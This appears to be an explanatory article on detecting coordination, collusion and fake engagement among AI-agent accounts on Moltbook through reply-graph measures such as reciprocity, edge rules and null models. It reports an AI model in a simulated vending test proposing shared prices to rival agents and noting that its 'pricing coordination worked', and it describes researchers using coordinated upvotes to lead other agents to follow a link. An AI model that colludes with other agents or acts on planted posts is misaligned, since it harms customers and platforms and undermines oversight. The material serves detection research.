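# Detecting coordination, collusion and fake engagement among AI agents from their reply graphs

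## AI-agent accounts, reply graphs and what counts as collusion

Coordination detection is the study of whether accounts on a shared platform act independently or together. It was first developed for human social networks, where a government or political campaign might run hundreds of false profiles. In 2026 researchers began applying it to forums where AI agents write the posts. These agents are programs built on large language models that can read, post and comment on their own. Here, an agent account is any account whose posts and comments come from such a program, whether or not a person prompts it. Its operator is the person or organisation that controls it, and one operator may control one account or many. A forum's public record shows who replied to whom but rarely names the operators. The reply graph is the network of those replies.

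### Moltbook

Much of the evidence comes from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that humans may only read. Matt Schlicht, an AI entrepreneur, opened it on January 28, 2026. The layout follows Reddit's. Agents publish posts in topic communities called "submolts", and they comment and vote on posts. The votes feed a reputation score called karma. Agents do all this through the site's API, an interface that accepts commands from other programs. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that people install on their own computers, and their owners typically give them a few simple personality traits, according to *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026).

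Agents return to Moltbook on a timer, though reports of the interval differ. The British software developer Simon Willison reproduced installation instructions that direct an agent to fetch a file from the site every four hours or more and follow whatever it contains. Stav Cohen and Joao Donato of the security firm Zenity Labs, whose tests appear in The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents*, described a default of 30 minutes. They also found that single posts stayed at the top of the "hot" feed for more than 17 days, so agents kept commenting on the same few posts. Thousands of unrelated agents therefore wake on similar schedules and read the same page, which makes their activity look more coordinated than it is.

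*Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, described a misconfigured Moltbook database that anyone could read and edit. The database listed about 17,000 human owners for the 1.5 million registered agents Moltbook was advertising, or about 88 agents per owner. Moltbook had no limit on how fast one person could register accounts and no check that an "agent" was actually an AI.

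The average of 88 accounts per owner is a poor guide to the typical owner, though. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Huamani that he had directed his own agent to register a million accounts. If the 1.5 million included them, the remaining half million come to about 29 per owner, and a few other enthusiasts registering accounts in a loop could account for much of that. Most registered accounts also don't post or comment. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) found 15,083 accounts that had done either in the first twelve days. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) collected 55,932 over fourteen days, and *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) covered roughly 185,000 active agents with more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. The first two studies cover nearly the same period, so most of the difference between their counts probably reflects how much each crawl captured.

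The open database also exposed the key that each account used to prove its identity, so anyone could have posted as anyone until Wiz and the site closed the last hole on February 1. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* concluded that such failures allow impersonation at scale and make identities ambiguous. Any reply graph that includes those first days contains an unknown number of edges from comments that their named authors did not write.

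Meta announced in March 2026 that it was acquiring Moltbook (Sobhan, 2026, *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*). Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs. Within days, the site replaced its five short rules with formal terms that make users responsible for the "actions or omissions of their AI agents" (AI News, *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*). The forum is still running, and in June 2026 its own counter showed 2,895,874 registered agents, of which 206,839 (about 7%) were labelled "human-verified".

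### Reading a small reply graph

The table below shows the twelve comments that five invented accounts, A to E, wrote on one another's posts. Each row is a commenter, and each column is the post's author.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 3 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | 1 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| **D** | 1 | 0 | 1 | – | 0 |
| **E** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

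Each account is a node. Each cell above zero is a directed edge, an arrow from the commenter to the author, and the number in the cell is the edge's weight. The graph has six edges. A node's in-degree is the number of edges that arrive at it, and its out-degree is the number that leave it. A has in-degree 4 and out-degree 1. The weights of A's incoming edges add up to seven, which means A received seven of the twelve comments.

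Density is the share of possible edges that are present. Among five accounts, each can reply to four others, so there are 5 × 4 = 20 possible edges. If six are present, the density is 6/20, or 30%. Real reply graphs are far less dense. The comment graph that Price and colleagues built has 14,067 nodes and so almost 198 million possible edges. They collected 192,410 comments, so even if every comment had added a new edge, the density would have been below 0.1%.

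All four of the other accounts commented on A. Judging whether that is suspicious requires a null model, a randomized version of the data that shows what to expect without coordination. Suppose each account keeps its number of outgoing edges but picks its targets at random. B, C and E each comment on A with probability 1/4, and D, which has two edges, does so with probability 1/2. The chance that all four do is 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/128, under 1%. But nobody chose A in advance, so the relevant chance is that *some* account draws comments from all four others, which is 9/256, or 3.5%.

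Now suppose that A wrote twelve of the sixteen posts on the forum and the others wrote one each. A comment on a random post by someone else lands on one of A's with probability 12/15. B wrote three comments, C one, and D and E two each, so the chance that all four reach A at least once rises to about 73%. The same table is rare under a null model that ignores how many posts each account wrote, but ordinary under one that includes it. A feed that shows one post for 17 days also concentrates replies on a single author, and a null model that leaves this out will often mistake ordinary commenting for collusion.

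Some conduct doesn't appear in the reply graph. Price and colleagues point out that Moltbook's API gives only the total number of votes on a post, without the voters' names. Accounts that only vote for each other therefore leave no edge in the graph.

### Coordination, collusion, inauthentic engagement and human direction

Writers on Moltbook often run these four together, and a good deal of confusion comes from that.

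Coordination is the broadest term. Accounts coordinate when their actions depend on one another or on a common controller, whether or not anyone means harm. Researchers can measure similarity, which is evidence of dependence but not the same thing. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) describes coordinated behaviour as "suspicious or exceptional similarity in user actions", whether or not the accounts are authentic. The paper also warns of organic synchronization, in which people who have never heard of each other converge on a meme or a hashtag.

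Collusion is coordination that gives agents an advantage that their developers, users or platform did not intend. Published definitions agree on the advantage but differ on whether the coordination must be secret. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, adopt the economists' definition, a coordinated deviation from rules or norms for gain at others' expense. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) requires that the agents coordinate secretly. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) accepts cooperation that is "covert or coordinated". Its example comes from a simulated vending business that Andon Labs uses to test models, in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to rival agents and later noted internally that "my pricing coordination worked." Requiring secrecy seems a mistake, because a price-fixing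 offer harms customers just as much in a public comment as in a private message. On a forum, the public offers are also the ones that researchers can find.

Collusion also doesn't require an offer. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations in which pricing programs learned to hold prices above the competitive level without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion. They add that it works best when a small set of actors meets repeatedly, can watch one another and can punish cheating. Agents run by strangers on Moltbook mostly don't meet these conditions. In the data of Price and colleagues, the median account's observed activity spanned 2.48 minutes from first action to last. A bargain between independent agents would therefore have to form among the minority that stays, whereas a single operator can coordinate fifty accounts without one.

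Whether those fifty accounts collude depends partly on whether we count owners or agents. Idowu and colleagues write of multiple actors, which could mean owners. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* counts agents, and treats centralized control as one explicit form of coordination among them. Counting agents is more useful here, because two agents with the same owner can also cooperate against that owner's wishes.

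Inauthentic engagement consists of comments or votes that misrepresent how many independent parties are interested. Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in the fourteen-day sample, posting them less than a second apart. After the platform intervened, their share of activity fell to 0.5%. Whatever the accounts' purpose, they made comment counts a badly misleading measure of interest.

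Finally, human direction concerns who decided that a given post should appear. Li tests for it by measuring how regularly an account posts, since an agent left to run on its timer should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person would prompt it at irregular times. He uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same mean, give 1.30. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li interprets as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1.0, which he interprets as human-influenced.

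Those percentages are less reliable than they look. Cohen and Donato pointed out that anyone running OpenClaw can order an agent to publish an exact text on a schedule. Such an account would pass as autonomous even though a person wrote every word. Neither score is evidence of coordination, since a person can prompt a single agent by hand all day without involving anyone else.

An experiment by the same two researchers combined human direction, coordination and inauthentic engagement. They opened multiple accounts, which broke Moltbook's rule of one agent per human, and used coordinated upvotes to promote posts that linked to their own site. The Decoder reported that within a week more than 1,000 distinct agent endpoints had followed the link and other agents had begun to post variations of the text. A similarity measure might well group these later agents with the researchers' accounts,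 because their posts depended on the researchers' content. But they had read a post and reacted to it without any agreement, and whatever interest they had in it was their own.

### From fake people to fake independence

The older term is "coordinated inauthentic behaviour". Meta applies it to groups of accounts that work together to mislead, where "the use of fake accounts is central to the operation" (quoted by Di Marco and colleagues). The standard example is a state-backed campaign in which people in an office, sometimes with automated help, run profiles that pretend to be ordinary citizens. Platforms that took such networks down later released the data, and Di Marco and colleagues used campaigns from Russia, Iran, China, Cuba and elsewhere whose accounts the platform had identified. For tweets about the 2019 British election, they had no such identification and could not tell from the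 data which accounts were genuine, so they dropped the word "inauthentic" and labelled the accounts only as coordinated.

On Facebook, an account stands for a person, so a program posing as a voter is "fake" in the sense of Meta's definition, and checking whether an account is a bot or a human is a sensible first test. On Moltbook, every account is supposed to be a program, so an accurate bot detector would flag all of them. For this reason, Li argues that the older methods cannot carry over directly. An impostor on Moltbook would be a human posing as an agent. Wiz showed that a person could do this with one simple web request, and in February 2026 the site added a puzzle meant to keep people out.

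Li instead asks which agents act on their own and which reflect human influence. That question is the right one for studying whether agents invented a religion, but it is only partly useful for detecting coordination, since autonomous agents can collude and human-prompted ones can be independent. An account on an all-agent forum can still fake its independence. To detect collusion, we need to know how many separate parties are behind a set of accounts and whether their actions depended on one another. The number of parties is hard to determine even in principle because, as Idowu and colleagues note, an operator can copy or slightly modify an agent at almost no cost.

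### Four hard cases

Suppose one owner openly runs fifty useful agents. One posts weather warnings, another summarises papers, and every profile names the owner. This is coordination, because one owner controls them all. It is not collusion on a forum that welcomes such fleets, but on Moltbook it breaks the one-agent rule, even though there is no obvious victim. It becomes inauthentic when all fifty agents upvote the owner's product announcement. The profiles still name the owner, but the vote count is misleading because it doesn't show that all fifty votes came from the owner's agents.

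Agents that belong to different owners but run on one model and all praise the same post are harder to classify. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School told Huamani that an agent with no instruction beyond "go post something on Moltbook" will produce something like a Reddit comment with AI tropes. Fifty such agents will produce fifty similar comments. One test for dependence is whether the other 49 would have written the same thing if one agent were removed. If so, they were not responding to that agent. Agents run by a single operator would pass this test too, so a second test is whether anyone in control chose the outcome for the group. The model's developer shaped all fifty agents but did not direct them at this post, so there is no coordination. If the developer had trained the model to praise the developer's own products, that would count as coordination. The praise does come from the agents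 of fifty separate owners, but it is worth much less than fifty opinions because it all reflects the tendencies of one model. The definition of inauthentic engagement does not quite capture that.

Two agents that trade comments for visibility are coordinating by any definition. Their comments are also inauthentic, since each agent presents its side of the trade as interest in the other's posts. Whether they collude depends on what the platform intends its rankings to reward, and on most forums other authors lose the attention that the pair gains. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* would not count the trade as collusion if the agents arranged it in a public thread, which is another reason to leave secrecy out of the definition. The main difficulty is telling a trade from a good conversation. In the table above, A commented on B four times and B on A three times, and either could produce those counts.

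In the last case, agents pass each other the answers to tasks. These exchanges are authentic, since the agent that asks wants the answer and the one that replies has it. They are what a company wants if it has set the agents to work on a shared problem, but they are collusion if the tasks are a test that each agent should take alone. The edge from one account to the other is identical either way. Idowu and colleagues call this the boundary problem. It arose in practice in mid-2026, when agents used a wiki as a message board. There too, the rules of the task had to come from a source other than the graph.

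## Turning posts and comments into a graph

The five-account table above counted comments on posts. Real threads also contain replies to comments, so anyone building a graph has to decide where those should point. Under the post-author rule, every comment in a thread adds an edge from its writer to the post's author. Under the parent rule, the edge goes to whoever wrote the post or comment being answered.

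### One thread, two graphs

Suppose A publishes a post. B comments on it, and A replies to B. C also replies to B's comment, and B replies to C. Finally, D comments on the post.

| Comment | Post-author rule | Parent rule |
|---|---|---|
| B comments on the post | B→A | B→A |
| A answers B | A→A | A→B |
| C answers B | C→A | C→B |
| B answers C | B→A | B→C |
| D comments on the post | D→A | D→A |

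If we drop the self-reply A→A, as Price and colleagues do, the post-author rule leaves three edges: B→A (weight 2), C→A and D→A. The parent rule gives five edges, four of which form mutual pairs, A with B and B with C. Reciprocity, the share of edges whose reverse also exists, is therefore 0% under the post-author rule and 80% under the parent rule. B has no incoming edges under the post-author rule but two under the parent rule, as many as A.

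Under the post-author rule, a single thread can never produce a mutual tie, because every edge in it points to the post's author. Two accounts have a mutual tie only if each has commented on a post by the other. Price and colleagues use this rule, and in their data 4,032 of 15,083 accounts both posted and commented. At most 27% of accounts could therefore have had a mutual tie, however often they replied to each other's comments.

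The rules disagree only about nested replies, which are rare on Moltbook. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Lingyao Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026; not the Li of *The Moltbook Illusion*) counted 19,580 replies to comments and 496,921 comments on posts. In the larger crawl in *A Comparative Analysis of Social Network Topology in Reddit and Moltbook* (Zhu, Tyson and Hui, 2026), nested replies were 5.5% of the total. On Reddit the share is closer to 40%, according to research cited in *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026). The choice of rule therefore redirects few comments on Moltbook, but it can still have a large effect on mutual ties. When a post's author answers a commenter, that answer is a nested reply, and it is often the only edge that would make their tie mutual.

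The post-author rule suits a search for inflated engagement, because a comment makes a post look busier no matter whom it answers. The parent rule suits a search for exchanges between particular accounts. Comparing figures across the two rules can mislead, since published reciprocity for Moltbook ranges from about 1% under the post-author rule to about 20% under the parent rule. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by applying the parent rule to both Moltbook and a week of Reddit data. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, also used the parent rule, but they took their human figures from earlier publications on networks as different as microblog comments and Wikipedias. Some of the divergence they found may come from differences in how the networks defined an edge.

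Some measures need an undirected graph. Hou and Ji merge A→B and B→A into one undirected edge and add their weights. Each mutual pair loses one edge, so the drop in the edge count equals the number of mutual pairs. Merging reduces the parent-rule graph in Holtz's *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) from 70,145 edges to 63,246, which means 6,899 mutual pairs in 3.5 days. It reduces the graph of Price and colleagues from 109,032 edges to 108,512, which means 520 pairs in twelve days. The edge rule may not explain the whole difference, since the two crawls also collected different posts.

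### Linking agents through shared communities

Accounts that never reply to each other may still post in the same submolts. To capture this, Price and colleagues built a bipartite graph with two kinds of node, agents and submolts. Each agent is linked to every submolt where it published at least one post. The links don't reflect comments or the number of posts. The graph has 10,191 agents, 759 submolts and 12,039 links, and 88% of the agents posted in only one submolt.

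They then projected this graph onto the agents, so that two agents share an edge if they posted in the same submolt. A submolt with k posting agents produces k(k−1)/2 pairs, which is 10 for five agents and 12,497,500 for 5,000. The paper compares three ways to weight these pairs. The first, raw overlap, adds 1 to a pair's weight for each submolt the two agents share. The second adds 1/(k−1) instead, and the third adds 1 divided by the number of pairs in the submolt.

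| Weight added | One pair, k = 5 | All pairs, k = 5 | One pair, k = 5,000 | All pairs, k = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw overlap | 1 | 10 | 1 | 12,497,500 |
| Division by k−1 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.0002 | 2,500 |
| Division by number of pairs | 0.1 | 1 | 0.00000008 | 1 |

With raw overlap, sharing a submolt of 5,000 agents counts as much as sharing one of five, so ties from the large submolt dominate the graph. Dividing by k−1, where k is the number of agents in the submolt, gives each agent a total weight of 1 from each submolt, either as four edges of 0.25 or as 4,999 edges of 0.0002. A tie from the small submolt is then worth about 1,250 ties from the large one. Dividing by the number of pairs instead gives each submolt a total weight of 1 and raises that ratio to about 1.25 million. Price and colleagues chose k−1 because dividing by the number of pairs makes the weights so small that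 posting together in several submolts has little effect.

Most of the projected graph's roughly 32 million edges come from one forum, m/general, where agents post about almost anything. A submolt with 8,000 posters would produce that many edges by itself. Reweighting doesn't remove any edges, so it doesn't correct measures that ignore weights. The projected graph has a density of 62%, compared with 0.055% in the comment graph. Its transitivity, the share of connected triples of accounts that form triangles, is 0.99, compared with 0.03. Both values are high because a projection links every member of a submolt to every other member, whatever they did there. When Price and colleagues left out submolts with more than 100 members, 804 agents and 3,368 edges remained. High-traffic pages cause the same problem in the wiki data from mid-2026.

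Down-weighting large forums can also hide collusion. Fifty colluding accounts that post only in a forum of 8,000 have ties of about 0.0001 to one another, the same as their ties to everyone else there. A threshold on weight will remove these ties along with the noise. Shared membership is useful evidence in small forums, but it is close to useless in large ones, where the analyst needs finer targets such as individual posts.

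### What the crawls leave out

Moltbook's API returned at most 100 comments per post to Price and colleagues, and requests for later pages often returned the same comments. Holtz had a limit of 1,000, which only a few posts reached. A cap removes edges from the busiest posts, which lowers the in-degree of popular authors and the out-degree of prolific commenters and makes attention look more evenly spread than it was. In *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) recorded 2,489 comments by 895 accounts on one post by an agent called eudaemon_0. A crawl capped at 100 comments can keep at most 100 of those 895 edges. In the capped graph of Price and colleagues, eudaemon_0 has an in-degree of 423. Li and colleagues, whose data end four days earlier, report 1,244, although they also count replies to eudaemon_0's comments.

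Missing edges generally lower reciprocity as well. Suppose a crawl keeps each edge with probability p, independently of the others. A reciprocated edge that survives still counts as reciprocated only if its reverse also survives, so the measured reciprocity is p times the true value. If the true value is 20% and the crawl keeps half the edges, the measured value is 10%. Density falls by the same factor if all the accounts stay in the graph, but it can rise if the crawl also loses many accounts that had only an edge or two. Real losses are not random, so dividing the measured values by p won't correct them.

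Price and colleagues could collect only top-level comments, those made directly on a post. Their method would keep B→A and D→A from the example thread but lose C. This removes mutual ties and makes every conversation look one level deep. Some of their records name a parent comment, but many of those parents are missing from the data, so the threads can't be rebuilt.

Crawls also miss whole posts, which probably matters more than the cap. Over nearly the same twelve days, Brach and colleagues collected 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments, while Price and colleagues collected 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments. Both crawls have between nine and ten comments per post, so the smaller one lacks most of the comments mainly because it lacks the posts they belong to.

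A crawl's method can also change halfway through. Li set out to collect every comment until February 5, then favoured posts with at least 20 comments. His sample covers 11.6% of the comments made in the fourteen days. Favouring busy posts raises the average number of comments per author and leaves out accounts whose posts drew few comments. Li also reported a fall in the four most active commenters' share of comments. Those accounts may well have stopped, but the size of the fall depends partly on the crawl, because they mostly targeted posts with fewer than ten upvotes, which the later crawl was probably less likely to include.

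Li found 174,282 comments without an author, 39% of his sample, and suggested that they came from automated commenting by the platform or an attempt to hide who wrote them. The cause may be more ordinary. Price and colleagues traced 2,842 such comments in their own data to API responses that gave the author's name in an inconsistent format or not at all, which they thought likely to reflect deleted accounts, API faults or redaction. Dropping these comments lowers the out-degree of whoever wrote them, and if a few accounts wrote most of them, it hides that concentration. Grouping them under one "unknown" label is worse, because in Li's data it would create a fictitious account with almost four times as many comments as the most active real one.

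Price and colleagues retrieved no comments for 1,006 of the 18,553 posts whose records listed at least one, because of deletions or failed requests. If moderators remove manipulative posts more often than ordinary ones, a late crawl will understate manipulation.

The largest gap is that votes are anonymous. Li and colleagues' data include 3.4 million upvotes, more than six for every comment or reply, so a count of colluding accounts based on replies alone will tend to be too low. Holtz also lacked data on who follows whom.

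### Storing events instead of edges

Analysts can postpone choosing a rule by storing each event and deriving graphs later. Mukherjee and colleagues did this for 30 days of Moltbook. In their format, agents, posts, comments and submolts are separate types of node, and each edge has a type and usually a time. In the example thread, C's reply is its own node. A timestamped "commented" edge runs from C to the reply, and a "replied to" edge runs from the reply to B's comment. Following the second edge to the author of that comment gives C→B, as under the parent rule. Going up to the post and its author gives C→A. The timestamps also show which of two accounts commented first, information that a table of weights lacks.

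Each edge's key combines its source, type, target and time, so a second crawl of the same comment doesn't count it twice. The crawler records when it first and last saw each item, and flags deleted or spam-marked items rather than discarding them. An analyst can then build the graph with and without the flagged items to see whether a suspicious group depends on content that moderators removed.

The format also includes snapshots of the feed, which record the posts on display at a given moment, so they can inform a null model. There are 31 snapshots of 100 posts each, 10.5 hours apart on average, so a post that entered and left the feed within a morning may not appear in any of them.

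The schema has an "upvoted" edge from an agent to a post or comment, but the dataset seems to contain few or no votes. It has 158,924 engagement edges and 158,965 posts and comments, or about one authorship edge per item. The bursts of coordinated engagement that the paper reports must therefore consist almost entirely of comments. Coverage is also thin. The paper lists 126,454 comments for eudaemon_0's post alone, while the entire dataset has 101,500.

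Brach and colleagues' dataset is probably the better starting point for most work on reply graphs. It has about twenty times as many comments from a shorter period, and it keeps each post's full comment tree, up to 31 levels deep, with authors and timestamps. The researchers removed spam and personal information from the text but kept the account identifiers, so the graph's edges are intact. The dataset has no feed snapshots and covers only the first twelve days.

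## Reciprocity: how often replies are returned

In the five-account table, A and B commented on each other, and every other tie went one way. Reciprocity turns that into a number, but there are two ways to calculate it. Over edges, it is the share of edges whose reverse also exists. The table has six edges, and two of them (A→B and B→A) have a reverse, so reciprocity is 2/6, or 33%. Over pairs, it is the share of linked pairs that are linked in both directions, which is one of five, or 20%. With M mutual pairs and U one-way pairs:

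edge reciprocity: r = 2M / (2M + U)

pair reciprocity: p = M / (M + U)

A mutual pair adds two edges but only one pair. When mutual ties are rare, r is therefore almost exactly twice p.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, counted 3,083 mutual pairs and 142,899 one-way pairs in nine days of Moltbook data. Each mutual pair counts as two edges, so mutual pairs make up 4.1% of edges (6,166 of 149,065) but only 2.1% of the 145,982 linked pairs. The paper says that 4.1% of "unique interaction pairs" are reciprocal, which, taken literally, implies about twice as many mutual pairs as there are. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, mixed edges and pairs in another way. They report that 18,855 of 1,151,825 directed pairs are reciprocal and give the reciprocity as 3.3%, but 18,855 is only 1.6% of that total. The percentage is right if 18,855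 is the number of mutual pairs, which would account for twice as many edges.

Neither version accounts for the order or number of comments. Zhu and colleagues found an edge reciprocity of 13.6% on Moltbook, but they were wrong to interpret it as the share of comments that draw a reply. An edge may stand for one comment or a hundred, and the figure doesn't show who wrote first.

### How much reciprocity to expect by chance

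Random commenting also produces some mutual ties. If every possible edge exists with the same probability, independently of the others, then that probability is roughly the density d, and the reverse of any given edge exists with probability d too. Chance alone therefore gives a reciprocity of about d. The physicists Diego Garlaschelli and Maria Loffredo proposed a measure that subtracts this:

ρ = (r − d) / (1 − d)

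ρ is 0 when mutual ties are as common as chance predicts, 1 when every edge has a reverse, and negative when mutual ties are rarer than chance predicts. The five-account table has a reciprocity of 33% and a density of 30%, so ρ is (0.333 − 0.30)/0.70, or about 0.05. Its reciprocity is therefore close to what random commenting would produce in a graph that dense.

The correction hardly matters in large graphs. Holtz's graph has 70,145 edges, and 13,798 of them belong to its 6,899 mutual pairs, so r is 0.197. The graph's density is 0.002, so ρ is 0.195. Mutual pairs are about a hundred times as common as they would be if accounts picked their targets uniformly at random.

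That factor of a hundred is less impressive than it sounds, because the ratio of reciprocity to density depends mostly on the size of the network. In Zhu and colleagues' data, reciprocity is about 300 times the density on Moltbook and about 380,000 times the density on Reddit. Reddit's reciprocity is only a little over twice Moltbook's, but its density is very low because the network has 7.9 million accounts and nobody can reply to more than a tiny share of them.

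Density is also a weak baseline because it treats all accounts as equally active. A stricter null model rewires the edges at random but keeps each account's in-degree and out-degree. The chance of an edge from one account to another is roughly the first account's out-degree times the second's in-degree, divided by the total number of edges. In the graph of Price and colleagues, which has 109,032 edges, eudaemon_0 commented on 401 accounts. Under this model, the chance that it commented on an account with an in-degree of 50 is about 401 × 50 / 109,032, or 18%, compared with 0.055% if density is the baseline. Two busy accounts can easily end up with a mutual tie without colluding.

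Hou and Ji used this stricter model and found that mutual patterns among triples of accounts were rarer on Moltbook than in the rewired graphs. If that is right, agents return replies less often than expected from their activity alone, though far more often than expected from the graph's density. I would not rely heavily on this result.

Rewiring keeps the total number of edges, so if some connected patterns become rarer, others must become more common. Hou and Ji found nearly all connected patterns to be rarer. This may be because they counted patterns in a sample of 5,000 of the 17,417 accounts, and that sample had fewer edges than the rewired graphs.

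### Why the Moltbook figures run from 1% to 20%

| | Dates in 2026 | Edge rule | Edges | Mutual pairs | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | Jan 27–31 | Parent | 70,145 | 6,899 | 19.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Jan 28–Feb 5 | Parent | 149,065 | 3,083 | 4.1% |
| Price and colleagues | Jan 28–Feb 8 | Post-author | 109,032 | 520 | 0.95% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Jan 27–Feb 10 | Parent | 697,688 | about 47,400 | 13.6% |
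| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Jan 27–Mar 9 | Unclear | 1,151,825 | 18,855 | 3.3% |

The mutual-pairs column is the most useful for explaining the spread. Once two accounts have replied to each other, they remain a mutual pair however many days of data are added. So if two crawls are complete and use the same edge rule, the one with the longer window must contain every mutual pair in the shorter one.

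Zhang and colleagues' data fail this test. Their nine-day period covers almost all the activity in Holtz's three and a half days, since Moltbook had only one post on January 27, and both studies use the parent rule. Yet Zhang and colleagues' data contain fewer than half as many mutual pairs as Holtz's. The most likely reason is that their archive is missing many comments. It holds 345,580 comments from nine days, whereas Zhu and colleagues collected 2.55 million comments and replies from fifteen days.

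A rough calculation suggests that missing comments could account for most of the gap. Losing edges at random multiplies reciprocity by the share of edges that survive. Zhang and colleagues have 21% as many edges as Zhu and colleagues, whose reciprocity is 13.6%. Multiplying the two gives 2.9%, not far from the 4.1% that Zhang and colleagues report. The same calculation for Price and colleagues gives 2.1%, about twice the figure they report. The post-author rule and their cap on comments probably explain much of the remaining difference, and they describe their reciprocity values as lower bounds. Because the windows differ and real losses aren't random, the calculation shows only that missing comments could plausibly have an effect of this size.

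The 3.3% that Zerhoudi and colleagues report is harder to explain. Their 40-day window includes all of Zhu and colleagues' window, and they collected 6.7 million comments, but they found less than half as many mutual pairs. Agents becoming less responsive after February 10 could lower the percentage but not the number of pairs. The difference must come from how the studies drew edges or from comments that one of them missed. Zerhoudi and colleagues' regular crawl captured only some nested replies, and missing these removes mutual ties in particular. They retrieved full threads for just 7,243 busy posts.

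The drop in reciprocity from 19.7% in Holtz to 13.6% in Zhu and colleagues may reflect a real change. Mutual pairs grew about sevenfold between the two studies while edges grew tenfold, so one-way ties grew faster than mutual ones. Newcomers who left within minutes and accounts that commented on thousands of strangers would both add one-way ties, but the totals don't show how much each contributed.

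Reciprocity also varies a good deal from day to day. In the daily graphs of Price and colleagues, it was 0.05% on February 3 and 1.42% on February 6. The later figure would look like a sudden burst of mutual engagement to anyone who had seen only the earlier one. Before calling a figure abnormal, an analyst should compare it with other days from the same crawl, under the same edge rule.

### What the human baselines measure

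Papers on Moltbook usually call its reciprocity low compared with human platforms, but several of the human figures don't measure replies. Zerhoudi and colleagues give a human range of 22–60%. The 22% comes from research on Twitter by Kwak and colleagues and measures mutual follows. It appears to be a share of linked pairs, so as a share of edges it would be about 36%. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the upper part, 30–60%, to Kumar and colleagues, and describe it once as a figure for interactions on Reddit and elsewhere as one for human online communities in general.

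Holtz cites reciprocity of 30–70% for "some human online social networks". This range isn't a safe baseline for replies either, because an edge in such networks is usually a follow or a friendship. A follow takes one click and lasts until someone removes it, while a reply has to be written and needs something to reply to. There is no reason to expect people to return follows and replies at the same rate.

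The best comparison comes from Zhu and colleagues, who used the same edge rule for both sites and found reciprocity of 31.0% on Reddit and 13.6% on Moltbook. They removed Reddit accounts with bot-like names. Their Reddit data covered only the last week of December 2025, which gave people less time to reply to each other than the agents had, so the real gap may be somewhat larger. Even so, Moltbook's measured reciprocity is a little under half of Reddit's, a much smaller difference than 3.3% against 60%.

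The agents' instructions could explain the gap without any collusion. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the file that agents regularly fetch from Moltbook has them look at the feed, perhaps comment on a post, perhaps write one, and move on. They respond to whatever the feed shows them, regardless of who wrote it. In 91.4% of threads with at least one comment, the post's author never commented. On Reddit, according to research cited in the paper, authors took part in roughly 30–40% of their own threads. If agents seldom return to their threads, reciprocity will be low even when every account is independent and honest.

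### Floods lower reciprocity and rings raise it

Mukherjee and colleagues list "abnormal reciprocity" among the structural signs of coordination. It can be abnormal in either direction.

Suppose a graph has 100 edges, 20 of which have a reverse. If a promotional account then comments once on each of 100 new authors and nobody answers, reciprocity falls from 20% to 10%, even though the other accounts behave as before. The four accounts that flooded Moltbook with comments would have lowered reciprocity this way, but so would a bot that greets every newcomer or one that posts security warnings under risky links. One-way commenting is evidence that an account broadcasts, but it can't distinguish wanted broadcasts from unwanted ones.

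A ring of accounts that comment on one another raises a graph's reciprocity, though the increase may be too small to notice. If fifty accounts all comment on each other, they create 50 × 49 = 2,450 edges, all reciprocated. Adding these to the graph of Price and colleagues would raise its reciprocity from 0.95% to 3.1%. In the larger graph of Zhu and colleagues, the same ring would raise it only from 13.6% to 13.9%. Calculating reciprocity for each account, as the share of its outgoing edges that are returned, is better. Members of the ring would score close to 100% and the promotional account 0%, whatever the size of the graph.

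People have run such rings for years. In *The Pod People*, Weerasinghe, Flanigan and colleagues (2020) studied "engagement pods", groups whose members agree to like or comment on each other's Instagram posts so that the platform's ranking shows them to more people. They collected 1.8 million posts from more than 400 pods on the messaging service Telegram. The median pod had 156 members and the largest had 17,301. Before submitting a link to a post, members must engage with other members' posts as the pod's rules require, and bots often remove those who don't. Posting in a pod was associated with more comments from apparently ordinary users on a member's later posts, but the study did not test with a randomized experiment whether the pod caused the increase.

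*Influencer Cartels* (2024) shows screenshots of one pod's Telegram group alongside the Instagram comments its members left. The Telegram messages record the agreement behind the comments, which a reply graph does not. On Instagram alone, the comments would have looked like ordinary enthusiasm.

A pod can also escape a reciprocity test because its members owe comments to the group, not to any particular person. If five accounts form a circle and each comments on the next two, everyone gives and receives two comments, yet none of the ten edges has a reverse, so reciprocity is zero. In larger pods, mutual ties build up slowly. In a pod with the median 156 members, where each member comments on five others chosen at random for every new post they make, about 3% of the edges inside the pod have a reverse after one post each, and about 63% do after thirty. A short crawl could therefore miss a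 ring that would be obvious in a longer one.

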